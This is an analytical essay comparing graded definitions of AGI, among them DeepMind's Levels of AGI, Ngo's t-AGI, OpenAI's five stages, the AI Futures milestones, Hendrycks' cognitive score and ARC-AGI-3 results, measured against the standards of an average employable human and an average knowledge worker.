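A definition of AGI with a single threshold marks only one point, but an accountant deciding whether to retrain and an official worried about runaway AI research need warnings at different times. Graded scales divide progress into several levels. The best known is Levels of AGI, which researchers at Google DeepMind first published in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) presented it at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and revised it in September 2025. They compare it to the car industry's scale for self-driving, which runs from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver.

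### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier definitions and descriptions of AGI. These included Turing's test, OpenAI's charter, and a 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that chatbots such as GPT-4 were already AGIs. From these they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. It should describe what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. The system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person.
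2. It should cover both generality (how many kinds of task the system can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks, without requiring physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. It should require the potential to do the work, not actual use.
5. Its tests should resemble real tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Researchers call this ecological validity.
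6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

"Levels of AGI" uses its second principle to answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. A chatbot that attempts mathematics, law and poetry is general, but if its answers are often wrong, it doesn't perform well enough to count as AGI.

Most work criteria satisfy the first principle (capabilities, not processes) because they test ability, and part of the fifth (ecological validity) because they use tasks that somebody values enough to pay for. They fail the sixth (the path to AGI, not a single endpoint) because an average worker is a single endpoint. Miessler's check, whether companies are replacing workers, also conflicts with the fourth (potential, not deployment) because it measures deployment.

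The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as better than most skilled people at drawing, but add that it may be only average in practice because most users can't write the instructions that produce its best pictures. The higher rating measures potential, and the lower one measures results in realistic conditions. An employer would care about the lower rating, at least until the staff learned to write better instructions.

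### Performance and generality

The scale has six levels of performance, and each has a narrow version and a general one. A narrow system does a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
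| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional, originally Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
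| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Skilled adults are people who have the skill being tested. For English writing, they are adults who are literate and fluent in English, so people who can't read don't lower the standard. A general rating is the minimum level a system has to reach on most cognitive tasks, though the system may do much better on some.

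In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed these models as Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision still dates this assessment to September 2023, so the ratings are not evidence about later models.

Todd gave the same verdict on the models of early 2026, citing more recent weaknesses. They were worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week, and played Pokémon worse than children. Some of this list may already be out of date, because METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours.

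Because the levels are based on percentiles, two systems that each rise one level may have improved by very different amounts. In the earlier example of translators, the average was 2,000 words a day and the 10th percentile was 1,700. If the fast translators are as far above average as the slow ones are below it, the 90th percentile is 2,300, and a Competent system needs only 15% more output to become Expert. In a field where the 90th percentile is three times the median, a Competent system would have to triple its output to become Expert.

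### Where the two workers fall

No level corresponds to an average person. The bookkeeping test can help place the average employable human on the scale. Untrained adults score 20 on it, recruits who have finished training score 60, and working bookkeepers score 80. A system that scores 20 or slightly more is Emerging at bookkeeping. If the skilled adults used for comparison are working bookkeepers, a system becomes Competent at 80.

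The trained recruit, who fits Altman's description best, falls in the wide gap between those levels. A score of 60 is three times the untrained score, which is more than "somewhat better", but well below Competent. A system could go from useless to employable as a trainee without changing level, even though that is probably the most important change for someone forecasting the job market for school-leavers.

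The gap nearly disappears for skills that most people have. Almost every adult in an English-speaking country can write English, for example, so the median skilled adult there is close to the median adult in that skill. The average employable human is therefore about Competent at everyday skills and somewhere between Emerging and Competent at skills that need special training.

The average knowledge worker is Competent at their own job almost by definition, because an average clerk is at the 50th percentile of clerks. Miessler counts a product as AGI if it replaces one average worker, but Levels of AGI might call the same product Competent Narrow AI because it does only one job. Miessler could reply that an office job involves too many unplanned tasks for a narrow system. That is a fair reply, since Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks make a system general.

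To be Competent AGI, a system would have to match the median clerk at clerical work, the median translator at translation, and so on across most cognitive tasks. This is close to the knowledge-worker standard if that standard covers most desk jobs. The remaining difference is that Competent AGI also counts cognitive tasks few people are paid to do, such as following the plot of a novel.

### The level depends on "most"

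Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks "most" means either. They would treat a system as general at a given level if it passed the majority of a future benchmark at that level, and they expect the required percentage to be "very high", though probably below 100%. They also suggest that finding tasks people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level.

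Suppose the benchmark has 100 equally weighted tasks. A system reaches the skilled median on 55 of them. It matches or beats an unskilled person on another 25 without reaching the skilled median, and it does worse than an unskilled person on the last 20.

| Meaning of "most" | Skilled median (55 tasks) | Unskilled level or better (80 tasks) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half | Pass | Pass | Competent AGI |
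| 80% | Fail | Pass | Emerging AGI |
| 90% | Fail | Fail | None |

The system has no rating in the last row because Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, and there is no level for AI that does worse than unskilled people. It would also fail under the third suggestion, since the evaluator could point to the 20 tasks that unskilled people do better.

These differences matter because Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI matches many earlier ideas of AGI and may bring rapid social change. A government using the first row would prepare for that change now, while one using the last row would conclude that the system hadn't reached even the first level.

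A graded definition therefore leaves the same details unspecified as a yes-or-no definition, and these gaps affect every boundary between levels. Morris and colleagues didn't write a benchmark to settle the details, because they thought the work was too complex and wanted people from many organisations and fields to take part. They imagine a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring mental abilities is a later attempt at part of this work.

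Their simpler proposal, that developers report the mixture of levels in a model card (the document that describes a model's abilities and limits), would help immediately. For the invented system, the card would list 55 tasks at Competent, 25 at Emerging and 20 below that. This would be more useful to employers than any overall rating, because they could check which group their own tasks were in.

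### The charter's place on the scale

Morris and colleagues also assign other people's definitions to levels. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging. They put two at Competent: Shane Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, and Suleyman's money-making test. They say the definition in OpenAI's charter better matches Exceptional, the 99th percentile.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't explain this last choice, which presumably rests on reading "outperform humans" as outperforming nearly all humans. But a system slightly better than the median worker also outperforms humans in an ordinary sense, and it would barely qualify as Competent (Level 2). The charter's definition could therefore belong at Level 2 or Level 4, depending on what percentile of human performance a system must exceed.

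Physical work makes the match with OpenAI's charter worse, because Levels of AGI doesn't require it and the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include it. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since the closure came three years after the charter and may only show what OpenAI thought worth funding at the time. If the charter does include physical work, a system could be at the 99th percentile on every cognitive task and still not meet the charter's definition.

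### Autonomy as a separate scale

The charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, but Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability. Their second scale describes how people and AI divide the work, and they estimate which level of AGI would make each arrangement likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AGI level at which it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
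| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | None needed; Competent Narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program that explains its moves | Competent |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance and feedback | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert |
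| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Exceptional or Superhuman |

More ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can choose a lower one. A learner driver, for example, may still need a car without automation after self-driving cars are common. Rating ability and autonomy separately is therefore an improvement on the charter. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system makes, the system becomes less autonomous, but its diagnoses are just as good.

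The drop-in remote worker belongs at about Level 4 of autonomy, because a remote employee does the work while a manager provides guidance and feedback. Morris and colleagues expect that arrangement to be likely with Expert AGI, at the 90th percentile. Median employees work that way every day, but employers trust them partly for reasons other than skill, such as knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues think AI would need the same ability at the higher levels of autonomy. An AI could therefore match the average knowledge worker's output and still need closer supervision.

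"Levels of AGI" associates large-scale job displacement with Expert AGI, but displacement could begin earlier. A Competent system does each task at least as well as half of the skilled people, and if it costs a tenth as much, firms have a reason to replace many of those people before it gets better.

### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) regard Levels of AGI as a valuable starting point but criticize its two columns for narrow and general systems. They argue that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasts of an AI agent's effects need to include the degree. They are right about the two columns, but their criticism applies less to the underlying definition, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower.

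Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale has six levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
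| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale separates AlphaGo, which only plays Go, from a Waymo car, which has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. Levels of AGI would classify both as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, on which the Waymo car scores 4 out of 5 and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2, although ChatGPT-3.5 is more general.

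However, G.3 is very broad. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a web browser and carry out long sequences of actions. The two differ in their grades for autonomy and goal complexity. An agent could also go from handling three domains to handling nearly half of all domains without leaving G.3.

Counting domains instead of tasks can change the level of the system that reaches the skilled median on 55 tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks form ten domains of ten tasks each, and a system succeeds in a domain if it passes more than half of its tasks. If the system passes six tasks in each of nine domains and one in the tenth, it succeeds in nine domains and is at G.4. If it passes all ten tasks in five domains and one task in each of the others, it succeeds in five domains, which is not a majority, so it stays at G.3.

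The first system is more general, and the scale correctly ranks it higher. But an employer might prefer the second, because it can do all the work in five domains, while the first would need somebody to finish the work in all ten. A high grade for generality is therefore poor evidence that a system can replace anyone. The result also depends on how the tasks are divided into domains, just as the earlier count of occupations depended on how a statistician divided up the hand packers.

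### How long the human gets

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI by time. A system counts as a t-AGI if it does better than the majority of human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo ignores how much computing power the AI uses, assuming that a system able to do a task at all can almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

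| Time t | Tasks on which the system has to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field |
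| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. The scale also covers groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n humans working together for time t, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year.

Ngo compares machines with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. He considers the question of whether a machine beats "most humans" at chess or coding neither well defined nor very relevant. Untrained adults are therefore not a benchmark on this scale, and neither are recruits who have just finished training, unless they count as experts.

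The average knowledge worker is easier to place but fits two rows, since most white-collar tasks are in the 1-hour row and large projects are in the 1-month row. A 1-hour AGI could do most of a clerk's tasks and still be unable to keep a month-long project on course. A system that only matches the average worker also narrowly misses the standard of beating most experts, because the median expert beats only half of them and "most" presumably means more than half. Ngo doubts that the exact threshold matters much.

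The time limit could apply to all tasks or only to those that experts can do properly in the time. If it applies to all tasks, a 1-hour AGI only has to beat rushed work on the longer ones, such as the bad report an expert would write in one hour when a good one needs seven. Ngo's examples suggest the second reading, which is a harder test. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using the time people actually take on tasks they complete. But METR measures a model's success rate on METR's own, mostly technical tasks, so a model with a 27-hour horizon is not a 27-hour AGI, which would have to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks.

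One commenter objected that experts can do remarkable things in a second because of what they learned beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could give instant answers about string theory that were far beyond the AI of 2023. The commenter had also spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with a laser, and could then immediately list the effects of changing the laser's power. They therefore proposed that the humans should start with only the knowledge widely available online.

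Ngo replied that a task requiring a month of research on lidar calls for a 1-month AGI, and that testing an AI on the exact questions an expert has been studying would be unfair. This is a reasonable way to compare thinking ability, but it is less suitable for jobs, because an employer pays an experienced clerk partly for being able to answer questions in a minute after ten years at the firm.

The same commenter argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new lidar might each take a person a month, but the commenter thought AI could do the first soon, while the second would need new kinds of AI. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, and predicted only that it would master them closer together in time than people might otherwise expect. If the gaps are large, we can't see this unevenness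 from a single value of t, just as we can't see it from an average score.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has its own scale, which it showed employees on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported it two days later in an article that The Edge Singapore also carried. The short descriptions here come from the document Bloomberg reproduced, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). PYMNTS gives further details from Bloomberg's report.

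| Level | OpenAI's description | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | OpenAI's own position in July 2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | "Human-level problem-solving" | As good as a person with a doctorate |
| 3: Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Able to act for a user for several days |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Able to develop innovations |
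| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | None |

OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" in a short public post that month, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). AGI is not one of the levels, as Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, even though the company's founding mission is to create AGI that benefits everyone.

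The levels grade the kind of activity a system performs and specify almost nothing about how well it must perform it. For example, an agent that works for three days and books the wrong flights is still taking actions. The two descriptions of Level 4 also set very different standards, since aiding an inventor is much easier than inventing something.

Neither worker standard fits the levels, because people don't acquire abilities in that order. An average office worker can work for several days on somebody's behalf but can't solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, and so would pass Level 3 but fail Level 2. So would most people an employer could hire.

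*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the higher levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had reported the scale as one for human-level AI. The objection is reasonable for Level 5, because no single person can do the work of a large organisation. But organisations consist mostly of ordinary people, so many copies of an ordinarily capable AI might do the work if they coordinated well. The difficulty of Level 5 also depends on the organisation, since a bakery with three employees would be a much easier test than a hospital.

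### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, mostly avoids the term AGI because people define it so differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses five named milestones, each with a short definition and a more exact test.

| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces an AI project's whole coding staff | Matches the output of the human coders without AI, using 5% of the project's computing power |
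| Superhuman AI Researcher | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete | Chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the top researcher, using 1% |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median one | The same distance, measured in standard deviations |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
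| Artificial superintelligence | Is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do 95% of those jobs at that level |

The first three milestones concern one kind of work, so applying them doesn't require deciding what counts as "most" of the economy. They also separate AI research from other jobs, a distinction that a regulator needs and Levels of AGI doesn't make.

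*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a second test for the Automated Coder milestone, which is met if the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test is easy to understand, but meeting it isn't quite the same as replacing the engineers. Suppose the engineers without AI could finish 100 features a year, while AI alone could finish 300 but not the ten hardest. The company might prefer to keep the AI, even though losing the engineers would hurt it badly. Comparing totals lets AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses, which a coverage requirement doesn't allow.

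For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, the condition is

s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median)),

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher. Since s(median) is 0, the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the top researcher is. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above it, roughly one person in 740, the AI has to be 9 above it, which corresponds to about one person in nine billion billion. Far fewer people than that have ever lived. The AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths. The formula is exact, but nobody could measure a real system against people who don't exist.

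TED-AI is the milestone closest to a work criterion, and its test is more detailed than any definition in common use. The test covers present-day jobs and gives the system three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The system must be able to do any 10% of the jobs at once, using half of the country's computing power for AI. At that rate, all of that computing power would be enough for only about a fifth of the jobs, so TED-AI could arrive well before firms could use it in every job.

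The test and the definition set different standards, however. To automate a bookkeeper's job fully, a system presumably has to do the work about as well as bookkeepers do now, whereas the definition requires it to match the best bookkeepers. A system exactly as good as the average knowledge worker in 95% of remote jobs would therefore seem to pass the test but fall well short of the definition.

The AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence refers to "the median professional", which it defines as the median of everyone who took the SAT, if they had all trained for the profession. It chose this definition because the ordinary median depends on how many people enter a profession and how able they are. The definition is similar to the trained recruit, but it describes better who the recruits are. SAT takers would be more academic than the average employable human, and nobody could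 find out how well they would all do in a profession such as surgery.

The names have stayed the same while their definitions have changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from 2025, defined a superhuman AI researcher as a system that did the best researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The detailed version required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. By December 2025, the Superhuman AI Researcher only had to match the best researchers' productivity. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described TED-AI as AI that can automate "all white-collar work", which is more than 95% of remote jobs and includes office work that people have to do on site. Comparing two of the group's forecasts therefore requires checking that they are about the same milestone.

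### The scales beside the two workers

The last two columns of this table show where each worker standard would fall, assuming the average employable human has finished the normal training for a job.

| Scale | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Average employable human | Average knowledge worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults as the comparison group; a percentile for each level above Emerging | The tasks, their weights and the meaning of "most" | About Competent at everyday skills; between Emerging and Competent at trained ones | Competent: narrow for one job, general for most cognitive tasks |
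| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality levels | Rough steps from one task to all cognitive tasks | How to divide domains; how well the agent must perform | G.4 if able to learn jobs in most domains | About G.3 for one varied office job |
| t-AGI | Experts as the comparison group; the time they get | The tasks; both uses of "most" | No place, unless a new recruit counts as an expert | Just below 1-hour AGI for most tasks, or 1-month AGI for projects |
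| OpenAI's five stages | The order of the activities | The comparison group (except at Level 2), quality and coverage | Passes Level 3 but not Level 2 | Usually the same |
| AI Futures milestones | For TED-AI: remote jobs, 95% coverage, preparation time and computing power | Whether to count jobs by headcount or pay; whether average work is good enough | Below TED-AI | At 95% coverage, seems to pass TED-AI's test but fails its definition |

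## Testing mental abilities instead of jobs

Levels of AGI and the work criteria both depend on a list of tasks, but there is no agreed list. Some researchers instead test the mental abilities that people use in almost every task, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists already have lists of these abilities and tests for them. These lists also stay the same when an occupation disappears or wages fall, which would change what counts as "most economically valuable work".

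### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow the theory, at least loosely.

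The definition covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each. An evaluator awards points for narrower abilities within each one and adds them up. In long-term memory storage, for instance, linking new pieces of information is worth 4 points, remembering the gist of stories and events is worth 3, and exact recall is worth 3. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
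|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing mistakes in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving an algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
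| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues set up for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57 is not a score for current AI.

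Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level AI and does not directly predict automation. They reject economic value as a test because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. That argument is good against the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft but weak against work criteria, because an iPhone can't do a clerk's job. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

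The well-educated adult is also rarer than the name suggests. Scoring 100 requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than a degree requires. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution of an integral. Many graduates could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid a superhuman combination of everybody's skills, but a perfect score on their test probably still requires the combined skills of several people.

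### What a total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total score can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but makes weaknesses count for more. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the generalised mean is

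M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p).

When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average of the ten scores. As p falls, the weakest abilities lower the result more. At p = 0, the formula has to be taken as a limit, which is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1, which gives a score of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5's score of 24% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make M(p) zero whenever p is zero or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If the replacement were one hundredth, GPT-5 would score about 35%. Both replacements represent practically no memory, so there is little reason to prefer either result.

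The method is more useful for showing which improvements matter. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, its ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. The larger increase seems closer to how much the same change would help a colleague who forgets everything overnight.

No single formula can determine which gaps in ability are disabling, because that depends on the work. A deaf accountant can do the job well without any auditory processing, but a call-centre operator could not.

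### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They would also measure speed, but they leave it out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware.

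An evaluation has three steps. First, the AI system does a wide range of tasks that its developers have not seen, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluator works out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile might put a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition.

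Equal access to tools is hard to arrange. If the AI can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search instead. But Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems with their built-in tools, because people use them that way. They leave evaluators to decide which tools to allow in each test.

They say that a system which lags behind people on even one ability clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means falling below the median, this is too strict, because most people are below the median on at least one of ten abilities, and we don't conclude that a forgetful engineer lacks general intelligence. The conclusion is much safer for a system below the 1st percentile, which would be missing something that nearly every adult has.

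The framework came out in March 2026 with profiles of three invented systems but no real ones. Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were inadequate, with large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics on new ones. The gap in learning matters for judging whether AI can do jobs, since Altman considered the ability to learn essential in a co-worker.

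### Learning unfamiliar games

AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI series of tests to measure learning directly. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run them, calls what they measure "skill-acquisition efficiency". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. By this standard, a chess program that needed millions of practice games would show less intelligence than a child who played equally well after a hundred.

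The third test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 simple games on a coloured grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median person who completed that level.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who each had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each one, but a typical person could not necessarily finish them all. On the 25 published games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human standard of 100% is another composite, made from whoever succeeded at each level.

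AI went from failing at these games to excelling at them within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

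OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by making the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan.

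| Model and games | What the harness provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published games | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published games | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of old moves | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published games | A program of the rules, which it tests and corrects | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
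| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of old moves | 99.9% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the published games, so GPT-5.6 Sol was far below or far above the average person, depending on the harness. The 95.35% score is somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran games on which the model scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, while people had one attempt.

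According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The choice of setup can change which model scores highest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with OpenAI's features but 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's best score as 97.72%, below Astra's 100%.

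ARC Prize's standard harness is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but OpenAI has the better case for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. An employer would also use the product with its memory features switched on.

Astra is impressively efficient in the number of actions it takes, but not in money. With OpenAI's features and at maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and covered at most the 110 unpublished games, which is at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus bonuses. Counting actions makes sense where each trial is expensive, as in a laboratory, but an office manager would care more about the total cost.

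ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and the foundation plans a harder test for early 2027. ARC Prize (2025) also set a higher standard, writing that AGI will exist when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but when it controlled a simulated robot in November, it couldn't get the laundry into a washing machine. Someone who limits the definition to mental tasks could dismiss that example, but would have to decide how much of the task is mental.

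### Human tests on machines

Psychologists designed most ability tests to rank people, who already have a great deal in common. Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, argues that such tests never check for common sense or awareness of one's own limits because their designers take both for granted. A program might answer an exam question about the particles in melting iron but be unable to say whether anyone can fold a watermelon.

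GPT-5 got full marks (10) for mathematics but 0 for storing new memories, because it learned its mathematics during training and then stopped learning. A person with full marks in mathematics must have a working long-term memory, because otherwise they couldn't have learned any mathematics. A full mathematics score is therefore good evidence that an employer could teach a person the job, but it was no evidence that an employer could teach GPT-5.

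The speed score is odd for a similar reason. GPT-5 got only 3 out of 10, partly because it was slow at tasks involving images and sound, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. But it finished GDPval's professional tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. Both measurements are correct, but an employer who relied on the first would misjudge how long GPT-5 would take to write a report.

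One reply is that testing every ability separately removes the need to infer one from another. Hendrycks and colleagues tested memory storage and found that GPT-5 had none. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, in case a model has trained on the originals. Burnell and colleagues ask for secret tasks in several formats, including some that people find easy. These precautions address much of Davis's criticism. His examples of strange mistakes also come from the time of GPT-3, which could fail a question because of a stray space.

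Tests of mental abilities don't fully answer his worry about rare disasters. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake on one task in 1,000, a test of 100 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Tests of paid work have the same weakness, because they don't include more tasks. Their one advantage is that an employer who wants a spreadsheet can judge the spreadsheet, without assuming that the system has the abilities a person would need to make it.

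### What employers and forecasters learn

Ability tests can describe their comparison groups more exactly than the worker standards do, though only ARC Prize has measured its group.

| Standard | Comparison group | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Average employable human | The median person an employer could hire | Leaves the job, training, place and date blank |
| Average knowledge worker | An average person in an office job | Leaves the job and the measure of performance blank |
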